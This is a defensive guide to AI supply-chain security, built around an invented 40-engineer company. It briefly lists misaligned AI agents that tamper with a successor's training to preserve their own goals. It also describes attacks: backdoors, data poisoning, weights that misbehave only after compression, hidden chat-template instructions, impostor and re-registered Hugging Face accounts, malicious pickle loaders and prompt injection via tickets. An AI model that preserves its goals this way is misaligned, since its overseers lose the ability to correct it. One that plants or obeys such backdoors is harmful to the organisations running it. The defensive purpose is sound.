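# Securing the infrastructure of AI systems: model weights, training data and agent access

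## What has to be protected, and from whom

AI infrastructure security means keeping control over what determines an AI system's actions: the trained model, the data that shaped it, the software that runs it, and the accounts and machines it can act on. Most of its tools come from ordinary computer security, which has long had ways to prove who published a file and to limit what a program can access. The difficulty specific to AI is that programmers can read the instructions in conventional software, but nobody can reliably tell what a model will do in a given case from the billions of numbers that training produces. An organisation therefore has to establish by other means that it is running the model it intended to, that nobody tampered with the training data, and that the model's access to code and cloud accounts does not let an attacker in.

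Many organisations start from an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, often through the website Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026.

### An invented company

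A hypothetical company with 40 engineers downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which are the numbers inside the model. At two bytes each, they take up 16 GB, which the publisher has split into four files of about 4 GB. The company then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a small set of the company's own material, 50,000 records that are mostly old support tickets paired with the code changes that closed them. To run the fine-tuned model on cheaper hardware, the company compresses each number from 16 bits to 4, which reduces the total to about 4 GB. Finally, it connects the compressed model to tools and uses it as a coding agent. The agent can change a code repository, use a cloud account, and open and close tickets through the ticketing system's API, the interface that programs use to call that system.

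By the end, the invented company has handled three sets of weights: the 16 GB it downloaded, the 16 GB after fine-tuning, and the 4 GB after compression. An outside publisher can vouch for the download, but the company has only its own records for the other two.

Fifteen terms carry most of this work, each shown here with an example from the invented company.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
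| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine what a model does | The 8 billion numbers in the download |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of a model's weights, as a file or set of files | The four files of about 4 GB each |
| Integrity | The property of not having been changed without authorisation | The file on the server matches the approved one bit for bit |
| Provenance | The record of where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it | A log with the publisher, the download date and the fine-tuning run |
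| Digest | A short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes | A string of 64 characters, noted for each file on the day of the download |
| Signature | A cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for a given digest | The team lead signs the digest of the compressed file |
| Attestation | A signed statement about how something was made or what is running | A signed statement that the 4 GB file came from the fine-tuned checkpoint |
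| AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) | A machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system | One file that lists the base model, the 50,000 records and the compression tool, with versions |
| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | The agent writes safe code except in files that mention one project name |
| Data poisoning | Adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves | Someone slips doctored tickets in among the 50,000 records |
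| Chat template | A small program shipped with a model that turns a conversation into the text the model reads | It marks which words came from the engineer and which from the company's standing instructions |
| Agent | A model connected to tools so that it can act on other systems as well as write text | The coding assistant that edits the repository |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows | A ticket contains a line that tells the agent to reveal a password |
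| Identity token | A short-lived credential that a service issues to prove who a user or program is, often through the OpenID Connect (OIDC) protocol | The agent receives cloud access that expires after an hour |
| Build system | The automated service that tests, packages and releases code, also called CI/CD | An engineer merges a change, and the service tests it and puts it on the servers |

### What a deployed model consists of

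An AI system running on a server has at least five parts besides the weights, which are what people usually mean by "the model". Someone can change any of these other parts without changing the weights.

Model weights need other files and software to run. A tokenizer cuts text into short pieces, converts them into the numbers that the weights operate on, and turns the numeric output back into text. A configuration file records the model's dimensions, such as how many layers it has, and can also point to program code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake model whose configuration directed the loading program to the attacker's scripts. If the user had allowed outside code, the scripts ran before the program read any weights. An attacker can also put malicious code in the loader, the script that brings the files into memory.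 HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of an OpenAI release whose loader fetched malware that steals credentials. Once the model is loaded, serving software keeps it in memory, takes in requests and sends back replies. Two common examples are llama.cpp and LM Studio.

The last thing to protect is the chat template, which is small but important. A language model continues text and has no separate channel for a conversation. Before every reply, as Düzgün explains, the serving software passes the conversation through the template, which builds the exact text that the model reads. The template can add an instruction to that text, either every time or only when the user's message contains a certain phrase, and the addition never appears in the chat window. Two servers with identical weights can behave quite differently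 just because their templates differ.

The template's location depends on the file format. With safetensors, a format that holds little besides weights, the template comes in a separate small file. GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own machine, puts everything in one file, with the template in a metadata table near the start and the weights at the end. Suppose the invented company downloads safetensors files and compresses them to GGUF. Digests of the four downloaded weight files cover neither the tokenizer nor the template. A digest of the GGUF file covers both, including anything someone added to the template before the digest was computed.

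### From training data to a running agent

The path starts before the download, when the publisher collects and filters text, trains a base model and uploads the checkpoint. The invented company downloads it, adds its records, compresses the result and passes the file to its build system, which places it on the server where the agent runs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, treats the deployed model as one component of a larger system and divides the places where an attacker can strike into models, data, software, run-time environment and hardware.

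They also argue that an attacker who already has access to the machines will often find it more practical to tamper with the AI component directly than to compute the finely tuned misleading inputs that much academic work studies. Such an attacker may want to make the system give wrong answers, respond slowly or raise a flood of false alarms, rather than copy a database as a traditional intruder would.

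*Mind the Gap* shows that an attacker can train a model to misbehave only after it is compressed. Compression rounds the model's weights, for example from 16 bits to 4, which changes them slightly. The attacker trains a malicious model while holding its weights within limits set by the rounding error, so that the full-precision version appears harmless and the compressed version misbehaves. The researchers tested this on three popular models and nine GGUF compression types. For one kind of misbehaviour, writing insecure code, they report a difference of 88.7 percentage points between the two versions. If the invented company tests its fine-tuned 16 GB model and then installs the 4 GB one, its engineers will be using weights that it hasn't tested.

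The final step lets the model act. Smith and Ingram note that a system with access to a terminal can run code, and a system connected to a database can run commands on it. The invented company's agent reads tickets written by customers and has access to a repository and a cloud account that customers cannot use. A customer could misuse that access by putting a prompt injection in a ticket, which would not require any flaw in the weights.

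### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security specialists try to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information, integrity means that nobody has changed it without authorisation, and availability means that the system works when people need it. In an AI system, theft of the weights breaks confidentiality, a planted backdoor breaks integrity, and an attack that takes a data centre offline breaks availability.

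The distinction matters in practice for the invented company. Its base model is public, so a thief gains nothing by copying the downloaded files. But someone who can write to the folder that holds them gains control over what 40 engineers put into their code. Read and write access are separate risks, and an organisation can guard against one while leaving itself open to the other.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity*, a report with recommendations for the US government, that integrity has received too little attention compared with confidentiality and availability. Companies already have a reason to protect availability, because an outage immediately costs them revenue. Confidentiality at least has a framework, in a report by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights against theft, which includes a threat model and graded defences. Integrity, they write, has no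 equivalent framework that maps the threats, defines security levels and sets out what defenders should do.

The claim about security levels seems fair, but the claim that nobody has mapped the threats is harder to defend. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, had already sorted poisoning and supply-chain attacks by the damage they do in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and had listed defences against them with their limits. The two documents also distinguish availability from integrity differently. NIST counts an attack that lowers a model's overall accuracy as a violation of availability, because the model stops being useful, while Banerjee and Aarne count it as an attack on integrity, because somebody changed the model without permission. The definition in the table above agrees with theirs.

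### Four ways integrity fails

Data poisoning does its damage before the weights exist. Nobody tampers with the training run itself, and the resulting checkpoint can carry a correct digest and a valid signature, so checking the file won't reveal the problem. Opinions differ on how hard poisoning is. NIST calls these attacks difficult to mount in practice because they require control over the training process, and it lists a few real cases: users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and somebody submitted doctored ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoning public data relatively easy because the attacker needs no access to the developer. They cite experiments in which 250 documents sufficed for a backdoor, and the case of the security researcher known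 as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on, which gave users a way past the model's safety guardrails.

These positions are closer than they look, because getting text into a training set can be easy even when steering its effect is hard. Banerjee and Aarne themselves describe the outside attacker's method as "spray and pray", and they expect more success from an insider, who can study the data filters first. The systems in NIST's cases all learned continually from whatever outsiders sent them. The invented company is in a similar position whenever it fine-tunes on tickets, because customers wrote part of that text.

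An attacker can also edit the weights of a finished checkpoint, which NIST classes as model poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne give this a low priority because they think it is easy to detect. In their examples, weights set to zero are visible, and random noise makes the model's loss, the measure of its error, jump away from the curve that the developer recorded during training. But both examples are crude damage, and a careful change to a few behaviours might show neither sign. Checking the loss also requires the developer's training records, which the invented company did not get with the four files it downloaded.

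Swapping a whole file takes less skill. The attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate one with it, whether on the publisher's account, on a download mirror or in the company's own storage. Banerjee and Aarne do worry about this attack, and it is the one for which they see a good remedy, which is signing each checkpoint and checking its signature and provenance at every stage. The remedy depends on getting the digest from a trustworthy source. If the invented company copies the digest from the same page as the file, whoever replaced the file could have replaced the digest too.

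The remaining route is to leave the weights untouched and compromise the software around them. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that many developers use to pass requests to AI models. On 21 October 2026 an attacker released a malicious version of it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker used the GitHub accounts of three of the project's engineers, one to change the release process, another to approve the release and another to delete the records. The malicious version stayed on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, for under two hours. It ran whenever Python started on the machine, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, and collected cloud logins and API keys. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM published by mistake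 in May. The company removed the file containing the key at the time but did not revoke the key. The malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times.

If the invented company had installed that version on its server, the 4 GB model file would have passed every digest and signature check, but the agent's cloud credentials would still have been stolen.

### Who would attack, and why

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by their purpose. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Ordinary performance tests catch most of it, and they concede that states have little reason to attempt sabotage at current levels of AI capability. Subversion makes the model work for the attacker, and Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three degrees of it.

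A model with a systematic political bias is the mildest case, because testers can find the bias by asking enough questions on the subject. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until its trigger appears, and testers don't know the trigger. Both are feasible today. Over the long run, the authors worry most about a secret loyalty, where the model pursues the attacker's interests on its own initiative, across many situations and without any trigger. They think current models lack the capability for this but that models may acquire it in the near future.

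Their threat model has four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Motive | What holds the attacker back | Likelihood, according to Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Military advantage, intelligence, sabotage | Diplomatic costs and retaliation | The most likely |
| Insiders | Ideology, recruitment by a foreign service, personal grievance | Criminal prosecution | Moderately likely |
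| Misaligned AI agents, whose goals differ from what their developers intended | Preserving those goals, for instance by tampering with the training of a successor | Probably insufficient ability so far | No rating for the present; possible in the near future |
| Terrorist organisations | Political aims, damage to military systems | Small budgets, limited skill, retaliation | Moderately likely to try, less likely than a state to succeed |

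Among insiders, executives pose a particular risk because they can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Junior staff who run the training jobs are also a risk, since they handle data and weights every day with much less visibility.

These ratings are judgements based on attackers' motives and means, not on a count of incidents. The precedents for the first row, such as the Triton malware that struck industrial control systems, show that states sabotage important technology, but none of them targeted a model. The report also deals with the most advanced models and US national security. A state has little reason to single out a company of 40 engineers, though it might well poison a public model that thousands of such companies download.

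The table deliberately omits criminals because Banerjee and Aarne doubt that they would bother to tamper with a model when ransomware, data theft or stealing the weights pays better and takes less skill. They consider one scheme that might pay, in which the attacker biases a model that investment firms use for trading signals and buys the favoured shares beforehand, but they reject it as too unpredictable, too visible to regulators and too much work. The criminal campaigns of late 2026 support their doubt only about tampering with the weights themselves. The Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes a trojan inside model files that stole saved passwords and mined the cryptocurrency Monero. According to Martin, whoever compromised LiteLLM was testing stolen cloud accounts within hours to see which AI models they could reach.

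So the ranking is different for the invented company. Its most likely attacker is a thief who wants the cloud account and has no interest in what the model outputs. Its own current and former staff are next, because any engineer who can write to the model folder or the training records could quietly do what an outsider would have to break in to do.

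## Tracing where a model and its parts came from

A thief could get into the invented company's cloud account by publishing a malicious model under a familiar name and waiting for one of the 40 engineers to download it. The company can only notice the mistake if it has recorded which model it meant to use, who published it, and what its staff did to the files afterwards.

### Making the inventory

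The inventory needs an entry for every model, adapter, dataset and hosted API in use. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that a program loads alongside a base model to change its behaviour. A hosted API is a model that another company runs and customers reach over the internet. Official lists tend to miss some of these, so somebody has to search the code. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends searching default settings and comments as well as the main program, because model names turn up in unexpected places.

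For each entry, the company records five things:

1. The supplier, meaning both the account that published the files and the organisation that the company believes is behind the account.
2. The exact revision. Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, which gives every version an identifier computed from its contents. "Latest" is not a revision, because next month it may mean different files.
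3. The parents, meaning every model, adapter and dataset that went into this one.
4. The licence, with the date on which somebody read it.
5. A digest of every file, including the tokenizer, the configuration and the chat template.

The company marks each value "verified" or "claimed". A reasonable rule is to count a value as verified only if someone at the company ran a check that would have failed had the value been wrong. By that rule, most of what a company knows about a downloaded model is claimed. Publishers write their own model cards (the description pages on Hugging Face), and *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) points out that without outside checks the information in them is only self-reported. Even a digest is only partly verified until someone compares it with one from an independent source.

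A company that uses a model through a hosted API never receives a file to compute a digest from, and the provider can replace the model without telling anyone. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months, while customers had no way to go back to the earlier version. The best substitute for a digest is probably to send the API a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and keep the dated answers in the inventory. A shift in the answers suggests that the model changed, but doesn't show how or why.

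### What SPDX and CycloneDX provide

SPDX and CycloneDX, the established formats for a software bill of materials, now both have fields for AI. They record the same basic details for a model as for any software package, including supplier, version, licence and digests. SPDX 3.0 adds fields for the model's type, training settings, known limitations and safety risk assessment, and it can link a model to the datasets used to train and test it. CycloneDX adds a model card with the architecture, datasets and performance figures, and a list of ancestors where a company can name the parent models.

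The formats therefore have fields for all five values in the inventory. But Kainan and Hershman (2026) argue in *Agentic process evidence* that both formats describe what something contains and leave out the process that produced it. The invented company could look up which of its systems contain a certain base model, but not which coding agent changed the training script, which tools it used, or whether anybody reviewed the change. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for this kind of record-keeping, and they propose their own format to fill the gap, but their point about the missing process still seems right.

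Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, makes the stronger complaint that both formats store a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. That is overstated for CycloneDX, since Vandendriessche and colleagues put a signature inside a CycloneDX file. But a signature only proves who issued the file, so if the publisher was wrong or lied about the training data, the signed file will be wrong too.

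The gap that Cesarano and Monperrus describe is probably the hardest to close. An AI-BOM documents one item, and there is no agreed way to link it to other organisations' documents. The invented company can name its base model as a parent, but if the publisher never issued an AI-BOM, the record goes back no further. Publishers may choose not to issue one because their data licences forbid disclosure, they regard their training methods as trade secrets, or disclosure could expose them to lawsuits.

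Current tools do not enforce what an AI-BOM declares. An adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. If an engineer updates the base model but not the adapter, the program may load both without an error and give worse answers.

Filling in the software part by hand is impractical because an AI system can depend on thousands of packages. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical AI system from 48 open-source projects. The projects depend directly on 4,664 packages, and including the packages those need brings the total to 11,508, with roughly 392 million lines of code. The researchers used a language model to suggest projects and kept those with documented production use, so the total describes one plausible system, not an average. A small company's system would be smaller, but its engineers would still need a program to produce the list.

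### Why a model's ancestry is hard to follow

Someone who suspects that an ordinary program has been tampered with can, in principle, rebuild it from the source code and compare digests. If the developers have made builds reproducible, a different digest means that somebody changed something. Nobody can check a trained model this way, because two runs of the same training on the same machines produce different weights.

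The main reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004, and rounds that to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, so the order of additions affects the result. The graphics processors that train models do many additions at once and do not always finish them in the same order. Over millions of training steps, the tiny differences accumulate.

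Cesarano and Monperrus conclude from this that a digest identifies a checkpoint but doesn't show how it was made, and that rerunning the training can't recover records that nobody kept the first time. The invented company's fine-tuning log is therefore the only record of where its 16 GB fine-tuned checkpoint came from.

Developers also build models from other models, and it is easy to lose track of which ones they used. A developer can merge several models by averaging their weights, and the result may inherit a flaw or a backdoor from any of them. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, so it depends on both the large model and the dataset used to train the imitation. Compressed copies of a model often circulate under the original's name even though they give slightly different answers.

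Cesarano and Monperrus contrast this with ordinary software, where they think each program has a single parent. That seems overstated, given that their own example system draws on more than 11,000 packages. The real difference is that nobody can confirm a model's stated ancestry by repeating the training. Steps that involve no training should still be repeatable. Someone who has a merged model's parents, and knows the proportions in which its developer averaged them, can redo the averaging and compare the results. Compression can be checked the same way. Cesarano and Monperrus propose that people check the repeatable steps by digest and rely on signed records only for the training.

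A second engineer at the invented company can already verify the link between the 16 GB checkpoint and the 4 GB file by running the same version of the compression tool with the same settings on the fine-tuned checkpoint and confirming that the resulting file has the same digest. A match doesn't make the compressed model safe. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates an attack in which compressing the published weights, without any tampering, brings out the bad behaviour.

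Records of the datasets and models used to build a model matter most when someone finds a fault in an early component. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. As Cesarano and Monperrus observe, no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could list every model to withdraw.

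How often the records are missing is harder to establish. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that provenance information on Hugging Face is often incomplete and that publishers rarely sign it. They also cite Siddiq and colleagues (2026), who found that ways for a model to run outside code while loading are pervasive on such sites. Cesarano and Monperrus give no percentage or sample size for either finding, so the findings are a reason to expect gaps in any given model's record but can't show how many models have them.

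### Fetching a model by name

A model's name on Hugging Face has two parts, the account that published it and the model itself, as in "openai/privacy-filter". Many programs download a model by this name alone. Anyone can open an account under any unclaimed name and call a model whatever they like.

In October 2026 the security company Pluto Security reported a campaign that took advantage of this (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). Somebody had used seven accounts to publish 31 malicious repositories presented as small test versions of Qwen2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The campaign targeted owners of servers with graphics processors, which are valuable for mining cryptocurrency. The most popular fake, "MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny", contained no model. If a user allowed code from the repository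 to run, a script installed a mining program and disguised it as part of the operating system. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

By 28 October that repository had 28,412 downloads, though Antipov relays the researchers' warning that downloads are not infections. The operation appears to have been modest, since Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Hugging Face's automatic scanners had not flagged the repository. After complaints, Hugging Face and a Chinese site, ModelScope, removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later. When Antipov's article came out, a copy of the most popular fake was still available from another account.

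The first half of the name would have given an engineer a reason to stop, because Alibaba's Qwen team does not publish as "MENXIANGYU". Other impostors choose more plausible account names. The fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found in May 2026 came from "Open-OSS" and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. Somebody probably inflated those numbers to make the repository look trustworthy, so a company should not treat popularity as evidence of origin.

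Checking the account name does not help when an attacker takes over the real one. Once an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, someone else can register the name and upload a model under the old name. Programs that still use that name then download the attacker's files. If the original organisation never moved its models elsewhere, downloads will have failed for a while, so its users will at least have noticed an interruption.

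Users get no such warning after a change of ownership, such as when one company buys another. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so they keep working. But if the old account no longer exists and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes precedence over the redirect. Unit 42 suggests that defenders look for model names that redirect to a different account when the old account no longer exists.

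The researchers tested this on two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model with hidden code that gave them remote control of the machine running it. They removed the code after each test. Deploying the model through the cloud service gave them access to the environment it ran in. On Vertex AI this was an isolated container with limited reach, and on Azure they got the endpoint's permissions. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that could be taken over. Google has scanned daily for abandoned models since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025. These tests were demonstrations, and the October campaign used impostor accounts rather than re-registered ones.

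Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes a related danger for code meant to load a model from the company's own disk. A path to a local subfolder, such as "models/support-agent", has the same format as an account and model name on Hugging Face. If the folder is missing on one machine, a common loading library will look for the same name on Hugging Face, where an attacker may have registered it.

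The remedy for all of these is to stop relying on the name. If a program requests an exact revision and an attacker has re-registered the account, the download fails instead of delivering the attacker's replacement, because the revision's identifier depends on its contents and the new repository won't have a matching version. Pinning the revision doesn't help an engineer who picked the impostor in the first place, so somebody has to confirm the account once before writing down the revision, for instance by following a link from the developer's own website. For important systems, Unit 42 also recommends scanning the model, copying it to the company's own storage and loading it only from there.

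### Signed records of the training

An attestation is the usual tool for recording how people made a model. Attestations commonly use the format of the open-source framework in-toto, in which a statement contains a subject (such as a file and its digest), a type, and the claims themselves. For a software build, the claims might be that a certain build system produced the file from certain source code. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, uses the same format for statements about builds and adds a scale of increasingly strict requirements.

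In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) adapt this to language models. They would put claims about training, such as the dataset's digest, the version of the training script and the settings, into signed in-toto statements. Claims about the release, such as the file format, the scan results and the permissions the model needs, would go into a CycloneDX file. A checkpoint would then have to pass a gate before anyone could train with it or deploy it. The gate would admit, block or quarantine the checkpoint, with quarantine as the default when evidence is missing.

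The idea is sensible, but Tan and colleagues have not yet reported any results. If provenance on Hugging Face is as incomplete as Jiang and colleagues found, the gate would quarantine many ordinary downloads, and somebody would have to deal with each one. A company of 40 engineers would probably make more and more exceptions. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often people make them.

AIBoMGen, a platform built by Vandendriessche and colleagues, shows how the recording could work in practice. Its central idea is that the person who trains a model should not write its record. A developer sends the platform a base model, a dataset and the training settings, but cannot run any code on it. The platform trains the model in a locked-down container, notes the software environment, and computes digests of all inputs and outputs. It puts the digests in an in-toto statement, produces an AI-BOM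 in CycloneDX format, and signs both. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check the signatures, or upload a file to see whether it matches the recorded digest.

This takes very little time. On a machine with a single consumer graphics card, each record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average. That added about 3% to the shortest training job, which took 13 seconds, and less than 0.2% to the longest, which took 231 seconds. Those jobs were tiny, and computing digests takes longer for bigger files. At an assumed speed of 1 GB a second, the invented company's 16 GB checkpoint would need 16 seconds, which is still little compared with a fine-tuning run of several hours.

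AIBoMGen's main drawback is that the developer cannot run code, so it accepts only a few approved kinds of training, currently classification and regression on tables and images. The invented company could not use it to fine-tune a language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues call it a proof of concept that is not ready for production. It covers only the training step and has no automatic way to link a model's record to its parent's.

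Some tools get their guarantees from special hardware. AICert, for example, supports fine-tuning in a prepared container and uses a security chip to tie the settings and the dataset's digest to the resulting weights. Such tools depend on particular machines, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from some of the protected processors that similar tools use.

### If the recorder is compromised

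AIBoMGen's records are only as reliable as the platform that makes them. Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that an attacker who escaped the training container could corrupt the process, and that one who stole the signing key could forge records. They also concede that a poisoned dataset in the correct format would pass, and the signed AI-BOM would list it like any other dataset.

Cesarano and Monperrus consider an attacker who controls the training machines and plants a backdoor in the model. The machines then sign a record of the training as usual, and every signature is valid. In ordinary software, an outsider could expose the tampering by rebuilding the program, but retraining a model would produce different weights even without tampering, so a mismatch isn't evidence of it. They conclude that in-toto and SLSA move the trust from the model to whoever signs the record. They say the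 same weakness has already caused harm in ordinary software, when attackers compromised LiteLLM's build process early in 2026 and the legitimate system released the attackers' version.

Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true or includes everything that mattered.

Sharif proposes signed records for a model's training data, weights, compression and deployment, and for each answer the model gives. Each record contains the digest of the one before, so an auditor could trace a single answer back to the training data. Sharif acknowledges that an attacker who obtained the provider's root key could still forge the entire chain. He submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. It is an individual draft and not a standard,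 and the March 2026 version expired on 2 October.

The draft also proposes a check for models that misbehave only after compression, but the check would probably miss the attack it is meant to catch. It measures how far the compressed weights in each layer differ from the originals, on the theory that unusually large errors may reveal tampering. The *Mind the Gap* attack works through normal rounding, so the errors should look ordinary.

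The hypothetical company can still make its records harder to falsify. It can keep the log and the signing key on a separate system that the people who run the training can't write to, so that a dishonest engineer would need access to both systems. It can also have somebody outside the team repeat the compression. Neither measure would expose an attacker who controlled the training machine from the start, because the log would record whatever false information that machine sent.

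### The invented company's entry

This table shows the company's AI-BOM entry for the 4 GB file that its coding agent runs on, in human-readable form. Most rows follow the claims that Tan and colleagues list.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| File and digest | One GGUF file, with its 64-character digest | Verified: an engineer computed the digest on the server |
| Made from | The fine-tuned 16 GB checkpoint, by digest | Verified: a second engineer repeated the compression and got the same file |
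| Parent of the fine-tuned checkpoint | The downloaded base model, with digests of all its files | Claimed: the training log is the only evidence |
| Supplier of the base model | The publisher's account, reached through a link on its website | Verified for the account; claimed for who controls it |
| Revision of the base model | The full identifier from Hugging Face | Verified: the download used it |
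| Licence of the base model | The licence named on the model card | Claimed |
| Parents of the base model | | Empty |
| Training data of the base model | | Empty: the model card mentions only "web text and code" |
| Fine-tuning data | 50,000 records in one file, with its digest | Verified for the digest; claimed that the run used this file |
| Training script and settings | Script version, learning rate, number of passes over the data | Claimed |
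| Hardware and driver versions | | Empty: nobody wrote them down |
| Outside code in the base model's repository | None | Verified: an engineer checked the configuration and the list of files |
| Scan results | | Empty |
| Test results for this file | | Empty: the engineers tested only the 16 GB version |
| Permissions the model needs | | Empty |

The company can fill in the last three rows itself. The missing test results are the most urgent because the agent is already running on a file that nobody has tested. The company may never learn the driver versions, though, unless the machine logged them. Only the publisher can supply the base model's parents and training data, and the company will record any answer in the table as a claim.

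## Inspecting a model file before loading it

The invented company's engineers should fill in the still-empty scan-results row of their inventory before they load a model, because opening some model files runs whatever code the publisher put in them. Starting the model and asking it a few questions is therefore a bad way to check whether the file is safe.

### How opening a file can run code

Pickle is a built-in format for saving objects to disk in Python, the language that most AI developers use. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Most of the instructions only create a number or add an item to a list, but some import a function from elsewhere on the computer and call it. Ordinary checkpoints need such calls to rebuild parts of the model. An attacker can use the same mechanism to call a function that runs system commands while the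 file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

Safer formats have existed for years, but pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so the format alone doesn't indicate a disreputable source.

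Adapters can carry the same danger. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository with two adapter files in pickle format. When Ali loaded them in a controlled environment, they ran system commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

Code can also come in separate files next to the weights. Some models have an unusual design that standard loading software does not support, so their publishers supply their own Python code. Setting the option "trust_remote_code" to true allows the software to run it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes how users rely on the platform's default settings, the platform relies on contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the platform to isolate and verify their code. As a result, the code can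 easily go unread.

The fake Privacy Filter of May 2026 worked without that option because its instructions told users to run the loader script themselves. The Hacker News reports that the script fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site, which let the attackers change what the script did without editing the repository. Pinning the exact revision would have prevented changes to the script but not to the command it fetched. At least six other repositories had a similar loader.

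Even a format designed to hold only data depends on a parser, the part of a program that reads the file, and parsers have flaws. Several known flaws involve chat templates, which publishers usually write in the Jinja2 language. In 2024 a researcher showed that llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running GGUF models, ran templates without a sandbox to isolate them from the rest of the computer, so a malicious template could run code on the machine. The developers fixed this, but Cyber Security News reports the same kind of mistake in 2026 in SGLang, another program for serving models. An organisation has to keep its serving software up to date even if it never accepts a pickle file.

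### What pickle, safetensors and GGUF permit

| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects, including the weights | Weights, with a list of their names, shapes and positions | Weights, tokenizer, settings and usually a chat template |
| Can loading run the publisher's code? | Yes, by design | Only through a flaw in the parser | Only through a flaw in the parser or the template engine |
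| Can someone add a program after the weights? | Yes, but an attacker hardly needs to | No, the loader refuses the file | Yes, the loader ignores it |
| Where is the chat template? | In a separate file | In a separate file | Inside the file |

Safetensors is the safest of the three because its loader checks that the tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up the weights, fill the file exactly. An attacker could still hide a program in the least significant digits of the weights, where changes barely affect the model's answers. But the loader would read those digits as numbers, so the attacker would need another program to extract and run the hidden one.

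The safetensors guarantee covers only the weight files, not the configuration file, which can bring in outside code, or the template, which is usually in "tokenizer_config.json" or "chat_template.jinja". Using only safetensors therefore addresses the risk from pickle but not the risks from loader code and templates.

### The Malspark scan

The November 2026 scan, which Düzgün published on the website Malspark, covered 3,273,389 public repositories, of which 226,310 were GGUF repositories. Five GGUF models turned out to be malicious. Two newly registered accounts had published them, each using a different method. The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the count reached 2,807 before Hugging Face removed them all on 29 November.

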